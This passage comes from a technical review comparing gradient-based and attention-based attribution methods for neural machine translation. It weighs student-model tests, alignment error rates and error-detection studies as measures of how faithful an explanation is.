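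The French results are also odd because saliency is 11.2 BLEU ahead of gradient-times-input under multiplication, while the two are less than one point apart in the 11 other encoder comparisons with that operator. The gap also appears in chrF, at 84.9 against 78.1, so BLEU is not the cause. Results with the other operators may help explain it. Of the 20 French students that received maps from one of the five methods, 11 scored within 1.2 BLEU of the unmodified student, compared with one of the 20 German students and none of the Arabic ones. With saliency maps, the French student scored 53.6 BLEU under addition, 66.5 under replacement and 73.4 under multiplication.

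Some French student models seem to have learned to use their maps while others did not, but this difference could be due to random initialization as much as to the maps. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report a single BLEU score for each combination, without repeated runs or confidence intervals, so their results cannot rule this out. Training each French student several times would show whether the gap is real.

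The usual tie between saliency and gradient-times-input probably comes from the L2 norm. If the numbers in a token's embedding $e_j$ all have a magnitude of about $c$, then for a gradient $g_j$

$$\lVert e_j \odot g_j \rVert \approx c\, \lVert g_j \rVert$$

where $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. If $c$ is similar for every token, the rescaling in step 3 removes it and leaves the saliency map. The near-tie adds to the suspicion that the signed sum caused much of the gap between the two methods in the retention test by Li and colleagues.

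The choice of layer seems to matter more than the choice among the four closest methods. Applying gradient-times-input to the encoder's last layer instead of the embeddings raised BLEU by 3.5 for German and 3.0 for Arabic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose that layer because the decoder uses its vectors directly. But those vectors also carry information from other words, so a high score for the fifth position doesn't show that the model relied on the fifth word. This version may therefore be worse for choosing which word to delete.

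### Human references, mBART and cross-attention

When the maps explained human references, the order of the methods was similar. These are the BLEU scores for multiplication in the encoder:

| Map given to the student | Marian-MT: German | Marian-MT: French | Marian-MT: Arabic | mBART: German | mBART: French | mBART: Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.82 | 27.01 | 40.68 | 26.08 | 27.12 | 40.68 |
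| GradientShap | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Gradient-times-input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |

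With Marian-MT as the teacher, integrated gradients beat the other four methods by 1.2 BLEU for German and 2.2 for French, but it did not lead for Arabic. In a near-repeat of the experiment, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained students that received the maps in only four of their eight attention heads. Integrated gradients then led by 1.3 BLEU for German and 2.4 for French, and again did not lead for Arabic. The order of saliency, DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input changed between the two versions. Integrated gradients may therefore have a small real advantage with these German and French teachers, while the order of those three methods looks like noise.

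The advantage almost disappears with mBART. Apart from GradientShap, the gradient-based methods score within 0.6 BLEU of one another for German, 0.7 for French and 1.0 for Arabic. Integrated gradients ranks last of the four for Arabic and ties for last for French. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that gradients become less sharp as they pass back through mBART's 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, twice as many as Marian-MT has.

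The mBART attention maps are a reason to interpret high scores with caution. They gave the last source token the most weight for every target token. The German student scored between 24.2 and 25.0 with these maps under addition, averaging and replacement, slightly worse than with no map. Under multiplication, it scored 39.0, and the French student scored 59.7, second only to its score with value zeroing.

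The student could probably still use the small differences among the remaining tokens. If two of them have map scores of 0.10 and 0.05, multiplying these by an attention score of 40 gives 4 and 2, whereas adding them to it leaves the results only 0.05 apart. The map was useful to the student even though it always ranked the last token highest. A deletion test would begin by removing that token, so a map could score well in one test and badly in the other.

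Using the maps in the cross-attention rarely helped. For human references, integrated gradients with multiplication raised BLEU from 27.01 to 31.7 for French and from 25.82 to 28.5 for German, but chrF rose by only about half a point or less. For Arabic, it lowered BLEU from 40.68 to 29.6, and saliency, at 42.2, was the only one of the five methods to beat the unmodified student. Attention maps from Marian-MT hurt performance in all three languages, although they were very useful in the encoder.

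Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the columns stop matching the student's words. Suppose the map explains "I read the book" but the student starts with "I did". For its third word, "read", it then receives the column for "the", and every later column is also one place off. This explanation is reasonable, but if it is right, the cross-attention scores depend on how closely the student follows the expected wording. The encoder does not have this problem, because it receives all the columns before the student starts to write.

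### Random and diagonal maps

A student might benefit from any extra input, whatever it contained. Nourbakhsh and colleagues checked this with maps of random numbers and with nearly diagonal maps, which link each source position to roughly the same position in the translation. They used human references and multiplication in the encoder:

| Map | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.82 | 27.01 | 40.68 |
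| Random | 22.98 | 24.85 | 37.96 |
| Nearly diagonal | 21.64 | 24.11 | 37.34 |

Both kinds lowered BLEU by about two to four points. The gains from real maps therefore come from their content, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the maps encode a meaningful alignment between source and target.

The random and diagonal controls can't show whether that content comes from the teacher or from the words of the target translation, because a real map depends on both and these controls depend on neither. A better control would use the target translation but no teacher, and the part-of-speech maps in the 2025 study come close to this.

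### What a map gives away about the translation

At test time, the student receives a map computed from the translation it has to produce. Unlike a normal translation system, it can therefore infer the translation's length from the number of columns and much of its word order from the position of the high scores.

One German test sentence, "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre", illustrates this. The human reference was "I thought that would be the end of it." These are the students' translations with Marian-MT's maps:

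| Map | Student's translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | I thought it was finished. | 9.91 |
| Saliency, gradient-times-input or DeepLIFT | I thought it would have been finished with it. | 12.55 |
| Integrated gradients | I thought it would have been over with it. | 12.55 |
| GradientShap | I thought it would be finished with it. | 14.78 |
| Attention | I thought that would have an end to it. | 32.47 |
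| Value zeroing | I thought this might be the end of it. | 58.14 |

The unmodified student wrote a good translation of five words. The reference has nine words, and so does every translation made with a map except GradientShap's, which has eight. With saliency, the student seems to have padded a natural sentence into a clumsy one to fill the available space, and its BLEU score went up. Counting the full stop, the short version has 6 tokens against 10 in the reference, so its brevity penalty alone is

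$$e^{1 - 10/6} \approx 0.51$$

Marian-MT's own translation of the sentence was "I thought it was over." When the students were given maps for that translation, they all wrote five words. Those given saliency, attention or value zeroing maps reproduced it exactly, while those given gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT or GradientShap maps wrote "I thought it would be." This one example does not show how often length matters, but comparing the average output lengths with and without maps would show that.

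If the random maps had the same number of columns as the real ones, they also revealed the translation's length, yet they lowered BLEU, so length alone would not explain the gains. But a map can contain other clues to the translation. For example, a contrived method could write each target token's vocabulary number into that token's column. A student could learn to read these numbers and reproduce the translation almost perfectly, although the map would not show which source words the teacher used.

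None of the real methods does this, but they may differ in how much they reveal about the translation for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In the earlier firearms example, a faithful map would give the full stop a high score. A map that linked "we" to *wir*, "all" to *alle* and "have" to *haben* would probably be more useful to a student model predicting which words to write and where, in which case the test would score the less faithful map higher.

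Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the student's advantage, calling the design an oracle setting and comparing the maps to an extra memory from which the student can reconstruct the target. They treat the BLEU scores as relative indicators of explanation quality. They argue that maps which better capture how the teacher's output depends on its input should bring the student closer to that output.

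That is plausible, and noisy maps should do badly, as GradientShap's did. But the argument holds only if a map's usefulness comes mainly from the teacher's behaviour, and the results for human references suggest otherwise. A reference may contain words the teacher would never have chosen, yet the methods ranked in much the same order as for the teacher's own translations, and attention maps raised German BLEU by about 20 points in both cases. These results are consistent with the test measuring how well a map links the words of any two matching sentences.

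### Maps that are easy to imitate

Nourbakhsh and colleagues have their own explanation for the differences between methods, which is that a student benefits most from maps that a transformer could have produced itself. To test this, they trained another transformer, the Attributor, to predict a method's map from a source sentence and its translation. Their main measure of its success looks at the three source tokens with the highest scores for each target token:

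$$\text{overlap@3} = \frac{|\text{Top}_3(a_t) \cap \text{Top}_3(\hat{a}_t)|}{3}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real column for target token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted one. If the real top three are the second, fifth and seventh tokens and the Attributor's top three are the second, seventh and ninth, the overlap is two thirds.

Across the eight methods, this overlap correlated with the student's BLEU at about 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the language and the operator. These figures are for Marian-MT's maps of human references, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues report the same trend for mBART and for the teacher's own translations. A second measure, which compares the order of the scores within the top three, correlated with BLEU at 0.74 to 0.95. For French with multiplication, it ranked the methods in the same order as BLEU.

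The accuracy of the whole column hardly mattered. BLEU's correlation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted column is from the real one, was only 0.27 to 0.56. It was also positive, so methods with larger errors tended to have higher BLEU. The positive correlation came largely from value zeroing, because the Attributor predicted its full columns badly but they helped the student a great deal.

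Each correlation is based on only eight methods, with attention and value zeroing at one end in BLEU and GradientShap at the other, so a few extreme cases could account for much of the correlation's strength. The rank correlations, which reduce the influence of extreme values, were lower, typically 0.65 to 0.85. Maps that are easy to imitate are also not necessarily helpful. The Attributor reproduced mBART's attention maps more accurately than any others because the last token always ranked first, but those maps were harmful for German with three of the four operators.

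If the explanation is right, it weakens the case that the test measures faithfulness. The Attributor might fail to predict a map because the map is noisy, in which case a low score is fair. But it might also fail because the map accurately reflects something irregular about the teacher, such as a dependence on punctuation that occurs in only a few sentences. A low score would then penalise the map for being faithful. Attention also has an advantage from the start, because the student uses the maps inside its own attention mechanism.

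The concentration of the scores tells a similar story. Nourbakhsh and colleagues divided each column by its total, treated the results $p_i$ as probabilities and calculated their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits for a column with all its weight on one source token and 4 bits for a column spread evenly over 16 tokens. Attention, value zeroing and last-layer gradients had lower entropy than the five methods and were more useful to the student. But if a model relies on many words at once, a faithful map would be spread out. The mBART attention maps had low entropy for the wrong reason, since they concentrated on the last token.

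### Part-of-speech maps that explain no model

The strongest evidence against reading these scores as faithfulness comes from the 2025 experiments. Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave students maps made from grammatical labels instead of attributions. In a part-of-speech map, a cell is 1 if the source token and the target token belong to the same word class, and 0 otherwise. For the earlier German sentence, the map would be:

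| | I | have | read | the | book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ich (pronoun) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| habe (auxiliary verb) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| das (determiner) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Buch (noun) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| gelesen (main verb) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This map is built without a translation model, so it cannot be faithful to one. It still reveals the translation's length and word order, and which translated words share a class with which source words.

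Nourbakhsh and colleagues made similar maps from grammatical roles, such as subject and object, and from named entities, such as people and places. They compared these with saliency, attention and value zeroing, using 200,000 sentence pairs per language pair and multiplication in the encoder. The BLEU scores were:

| Map | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
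| None | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| Saliency | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |
| Attention | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| Value zeroing | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| Part of speech | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |
| Grammatical role | 37.67 | 38.23 | 15.14 | 13.82 |
| Named entity | 27.80 | 29.04 | 15.41 | 11.60 |

Part-of-speech maps beat saliency for all four language pairs and beat every attribution method for French–English and Spanish–Italian. They did worse than attention and value zeroing for the other two pairs. The comparison is not quite even, because each attribution map had a single 1 per source token, while a part-of-speech map can have several. But part-of-speech maps don't explain any model, and they raised BLEU by nearly 15 points for French–English, so a large gain does not require a faithful map.

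Nourbakhsh and colleagues read the results differently. They take the gains from attention and value zeroing as a sign that these maps contain valuable cues about alignment, and use the grammatical maps to find out what kind of cues. For each attribution method, they measured the share of the 1s in a part-of-speech map that the attribution map also contained:

| Attribution map | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
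|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 25.30% | 28.92% | 31.78% | 30.17% |
| Attention | 26.56% | 41.16% | 32.89% | 37.44% |
| Value zeroing | 14.64% | 21.31% | 21.02% | 24.88% |

Saliency agreed with the part-of-speech maps more than value zeroing did, but helped the student much less. The paper suggests that saliency adds noise where it departs from the grammatical labels. Attention and value zeroing mostly agreed with each other, overlapping by 57% to 67%, while attention and saliency overlapped by 22% to 25%.

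The way they built the maps may also have put saliency at a disadvantage. For each source token, they kept only the target token with the highest score. They don't describe first putting the columns on a common scale, so a target token with large gradients could have the highest score for most source tokens. With the earlier columns of (6, 3, 1) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), all three source tokens would be matched to the first target token. This affects attention less, because its weights add up to 1 for every target token. In the 2026 experiments, which rescaled each column and kept all the scores, saliency raised French–English BLEU by 10.9 points instead of 1.2.

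Giving the student maps only during training would make the test fairer, since the student could not read the answer from a map at test time. Nourbakhsh and colleagues propose such a design as future work, but their aim is to avoid needing new attributions for every sentence the student translates. Running this design with all five methods, several random starts and part-of-speech maps as a control would show whether any of the gains remain when the student no longer has information about the target.

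## Agreement with human word alignments and error annotations

Researchers have measured the plausibility of attribution scores by comparing them with two kinds of human annotation. Word alignments link each word of a translation to the source words it translates, and error annotations mark the words that are wrong. In the alignment tests, gradient-times-input was among the best methods in some cases and the worst in others, depending mainly on the model and on whether the researchers smoothed the gradients.

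### Alignment error rate

To turn an attribution map into a word alignment, a researcher links each target word to the source word with the highest score in its column. Annotators make their own links and label each one as sure or merely possible. If $A$ is the set of links from the map, $S$ the sure links and $P$ all the annotators' links, both sure and possible, the alignment error rate (AER) is

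$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Lower is better, and papers usually give the result as a percentage.

The earlier map for "It has always taken place." and "Elle a toujours eu lieu." gives six links: It–*Elle*, has–*a*, always–*toujours*, place–*eu*, place–*lieu* and one between the full stops. Suppose the annotators mark taken–*eu* and place–*lieu* as sure, along with the four links outside the idiom, and mark taken–*lieu* and place–*eu* as possible. Five of the map's links are then sure and all six are at least possible:

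$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{5 + 6}{6 + 6} \approx 8.3\%$$

The same map would have an AER of 16.7% if the annotators had left out the two possible links, and 0% if they had marked all four links within the idiom as merely possible.

A faithful map can also have a high AER. In the firearms example, the model's translation of "we all have" depended on the full stop, but AER would count a link to the full stop as an error. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* describes a finding that models translating a verb attend to other words as well as the aligned verb. AER also ignores the target prefix and every source word below the top-ranked one.

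Some target words have no aligned source word. In one Chinese–English example from Li and colleagues, the translation is "The airfields were crowded with airplanes as a result of many flight delays." The annotators linked "as a result of" to nothing in the source. The model must have based these words on something, but AER skips them. Unaligned words made up 4.7% to 9.2% of the target words in the three test sets Li and colleagues used.

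### Gradient-times-input with and without smoothing

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used gradient-times-input with a signed sum. They arrived at it by treating each source word as a vector with a 1 in that word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the word's embedding $e_j$. If $z_j$ is the entry that equals 1, the chain rule gives

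$$\frac{\partial p(y_t)}{\partial z_j} = \frac{\partial p(y_t)}{\partial e_j} \cdot e_j$$

They then smoothed the scores with SmoothGrad, a method from image recognition. It adds random noise to the embeddings, computes the scores, repeats this $n$ times and averages the results:

$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} a_j\big(e + \epsilon^{(r)}\big), \qquad \epsilon^{(r)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

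They used $n = 30$ and $\sigma = 0.15$ to reduce the effects of saturation and of gradients that change sharply between nearby points.

They compared this method with attention and with saliency, which they computed as the mean absolute gradient. The test sets had human alignments for 508 German–English, 447 English–French and 248 Romanian–English sentence pairs, and the models had to produce the human translations. These are the AERs for translation into English:

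| Model | Method | German | French | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Attention | 38.5 | 27.4 | 40.9 |
| | Saliency | 39.0 | 29.2 | 41.9 |
| | Saliency, smoothed | 40.7 | 28.1 | 43.5 |
| | Gradient-times-input | 33.1 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| | Gradient-times-input, smoothed | 27.3 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
| LSTM | Attention | 42.8 | 38.0 | 47.1 |
| | Saliency | 41.0 | 37.1 | 44.5 |
| | Saliency, smoothed | 39.4 | 36.2 | 45.7 |
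| | Gradient-times-input | 47.5 | 41.6 | 54.2 |
| | Gradient-times-input, smoothed | 31.4 | 25.0 | 40.4 |
| Transformer | Attention | 53.4 | 48.7 | 51.6 |
| | Saliency | 51.1 | 47.9 | 46.7 |
| | Saliency, smoothed | 36.4 | 25.5 | 41.3 |
| | Gradient-times-input | 77.7 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| | Gradient-times-input, smoothed | 36.4 | 25.9 | 41.2 |

On the transformer, smoothing cut the AER of gradient-times-input by about half or more, leaving it almost equal to that of smoothed saliency. On the other two architectures, smoothed gradient-times-input was clearly the best method. Ding and colleagues chose the noise settings using 30 of the German–English test sentences, but the same settings worked for the other languages. Smoothing the attention weights in the same way usually made them worse.

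Ding and colleagues conclude that a transformer's gradient at a single point is a poor guide to the model's wider behaviour. In one German sentence, *wir* had a very low score for "we" before smoothing and the highest score afterwards. With too much noise ($\sigma = 0.3$), the alignment was almost random.

Smoothing also spread the scores over more source words. The average entropy of the German–English transformer's maps rose from 1.91 to 2.76 as their AER fell. Attention had a lower entropy, 1.73, but a much higher AER than the smoothed maps. In the second-model tests, more concentrated maps were more useful, so the two kinds of test can rank the maps differently.

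Ding and colleagues prefer signed scores because people link a target word only to source words that made it more likely. In one example, the German *nur* ("only") had a high saliency for "should" but a strongly negative gradient-times-input score. The signed score gives the better alignment, since *nur* does not mean "should". But if that score is accurate, *nur* affected the probability of "should", and its high saliency correctly reflects that effect.

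GIZA++, an alignment tool that does not use the translation model, had the best AERs in the comparison: 21.0 for German, 9.8 for French and 28.7 for Romanian. Its alignments cannot explain what the translation model did, so a method can achieve a low AER without producing a faithful map. Ding and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers avoid word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods because alignments are ambiguous. They could not separate errors of the attribution method from errors of the translation model or disagreements about the correct links.

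### Why Li and colleagues found the opposite

Gradient-times-input had the worst AER in all three tests by Li and colleagues, as it did in their retention tests:

| Test | Prediction difference | Saliency (L1 norm) | Attention | Gradient-times-input (signed sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT Chinese–English | 50.6 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 79.2 |
| WMT Chinese–English | 32.7 | 49.3 | 42.1 | 79.2 |
| WMT German–English | 34.1 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 73.5 |

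The conflict with Ding and colleagues mostly disappears once their unsmoothed results are set beside these. Both studies used the same 508 German–English sentence pairs:

| Transformer | Saliency | Attention | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, no smoothing | 48.1 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Ding and colleagues, no smoothing | 51.1 | 53.4 | 77.7 |
| Ding and colleagues, smoothing | 36.4 | 55.8 | 36.4 |

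The two unsmoothed rows have the same order and similar values, although Li and colleagues trained their model on more than twice as many sentence pairs. Smoothing is therefore the most likely reason for the different conclusions. The treatment of negative scores cannot be the reason, because both studies used a signed sum for gradient-times-input. The use of human translations probably does not matter much either, since unsmoothed gradient-times-input still scored between 71.9 and 78.9 when Ding and colleagues let their transformers translate freely. An automatic tool supplied the correct alignments for that test.

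Agreement also depends on the architecture. Without smoothing, gradient-times-input beat attention on the convolutional model for German, French and Romanian, but did worse than attention on the LSTM and much worse on the transformer. Li and colleagues report alignment results only for transformers.

It is still unclear why the unsmoothed scores are so poor on transformers. As in the retention test, the signed sum may be the cause, but neither study tried a norm instead. Averaging over noisy copies would reduce the small errors that matter when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. The unsmoothed scores seem to contain some information, since choosing source words at random would give an AER of about 95% in a 20-word sentence with one correct link per target word.

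Li and colleagues did not smooth the gradients in their retention test, which is a more important gap. Smoothing might make gradient-times-input much more faithful, or it might only make the map look more like a human alignment. Integrated gradients and GradientShap also average gradients over several points, so they might reduce the same noise, but neither study tested either method or DeepLIFT.

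AER and the retention test can also give different rankings. On WMT Chinese–English, attention had a better AER than saliency, but saliency ranked higher with the self-attention proxy. Li and colleagues see no contradiction, because AER depends on human judgment, while their own test depends on the model's predictions.

### Attention weights and the contribution of the source

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that attention weights can be informative even when they align words badly. They trained five German–English transformers from different random starts, and the attention weights from the best layer had an average AER of 47.7. Links to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark accounted for 60.6% of the errors. Ignoring the attention to those tokens lowered the AER to 39.3.

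They also compared the attention weights with the alignment of the target token the decoder had just received, instead of the one it was about to produce. This lowered the AER to 29.8. However, Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that this comparison reveals less about how the source affects the output, because the decoder already has that token.

The title of their paper says that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". To support this, they measured how much each prediction depends on the source as a whole. They added a little noise to all the source embeddings, left the target prefix unchanged, and calculated the variance of the target token's probability over $N$ noisy copies:

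$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(p_n - \bar{p}\big)^2$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability given the $n$th noisy copy and $\bar{p}$ is the average. They measured the contribution of the target prefix in the same way, by adding noise to the prefix and leaving the source unchanged.

In their main example, when the model predicted "gentlemen" after "ladies and", the prefix contributed a lot and the attention went mostly to the final source tokens. The first piece of the name "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source. This fits their explanation that the model attends to a nearly empty token when its prediction depends little on the source.

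The measure has an important limit. The noise had a standard deviation of only 1% of each embedding's length, so a straight-line approximation should usually be accurate:

$$C_S(y_t) \approx 0.01^2 \sum_j \lVert e_j \rVert^2 \, \lVert g_j \rVert^2$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for source token $j$. The contribution is therefore close to a sum of squared saliency scores, weighted by the squared lengths of the embeddings. Like saliency, it can miss a token whose effect has saturated.

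It also gives one number for the whole source sentence, so it cannot confirm that the source word with the most attention is the one that mattered. Ferrando and Costa-jussà report these contributions for a single sentence, while their statistics for the whole test set show where the attention went. For example, more than half the attention went to the final tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 4.5% of auxiliary verbs. They did not delete any source words. Their evidence supports using attention to judge how much the model draws on the source, but not to rank source words.

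### Finding translation errors

Error-detection studies apply attribution methods to a quality-estimation model rather than to the translation model. The quality-estimation model takes a source sentence and a finished translation, and predicts how good the translation is. If it gives a low score because of a mistranslated word, an attribution method should rank that word highly. The results don't directly show why the translation model produced the word.

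Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, applied integrated gradients to the hidden layers of a quality-estimation model. They used translations into English and treated a word as wrong if a professional editor had changed it. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a wrong word gets a higher score than a correct one (0.5 is chance), and how often the top-ranked word was wrong:

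| Word scores | Romanian: AUC | Romanian: top word wrong | Estonian: AUC | Estonian: top word wrong | Nepali: AUC | Nepali: top word wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 84% | 0.66 | 72% | 0.66 | 91% |
| Attention | 0.79 | 80% | 0.65 | 52% | 0.69 | 88% |
| Translation model's log probabilities | 0.74 | 66% | 0.69 | 65% | 0.64 | 78% |

Integrated gradients most often ranked a wrong word first, although 66% of the words in the Nepali test were wrong. The last row shows the result of ranking words by their improbability under the translation model, without an attribution method. Its AUC is close to that of integrated gradients, so a method can find errors without explaining the quality-estimation model's score.

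The best results for integrated gradients came from layers 9 to 11. Fomicheva and colleagues argue that scores for the input embeddings can hardly identify errors, because a word is only wrong in relation to its context. The vectors in later layers contain that context, so a high score may not reflect the word in that position, as with the last-layer maps in the second-model tests.

Eksi, Gelbing and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Errors in Machine Translation with Absolute Gradient Ensembles*, tested DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input at the embedding layer of another quality-estimation model, MonoTransQuest. Taking the absolute value of each word's score raised the AUC considerably:

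| Method | Romanian: signed | Romanian: absolute | Estonian: signed | Estonian: absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.544 | 0.675 | 0.545 | 0.621 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.567 | 0.645 | 0.534 | 0.589 |

LIME scored 0.619 for Romanian and 0.592 for Estonian. It could take more than 30 seconds per sentence, while gradient-times-input took about 0.1 seconds.

Ding and colleagues wanted to exclude words with a negative influence, but here a large score of either sign can point to an error. The comparison is partly confounded because Eksi and colleagues also changed how they merged word pieces, taking the lowest score for signed values and the highest for absolute ones. With absolute scores, DeepLIFT leads gradient-times-input by about 0.03, one of the few differences between the two methods in work related to translation. This lead did not clearly hold for other languages. The German–Chinese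 and Russian–German tests had only 20 sentence pairs each, and two of the Russian–German results are identical to the Estonian ones, which suggests a copying error.

Human labels also add uncertainty. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva et al., 2021) gives the example "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal." An editor moved the date to the front, so labels based on the edits count every word as wrong. When annotators marked errors directly, most chose only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". On the shared task's new test set, chance-corrected agreement between annotators on individual words ranged from 0.42 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

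Eksi and colleagues entered this competition with a combination of absolute DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input scores for Romanian and Estonian. On the translated words, their entry had an AUC of 0.68 for Romanian and 0.66 for Estonian, while an entry based on attention weights scaled by the length of the value vectors reached 0.88 and 0.82. Neither entry was trained on word-level labels. The organisers suggest that the gradient-based entry did worse because it computed gradients at the embedding layer. The two teams also used different quality-estimation models, so the gap may not be due to the attribution method alone.
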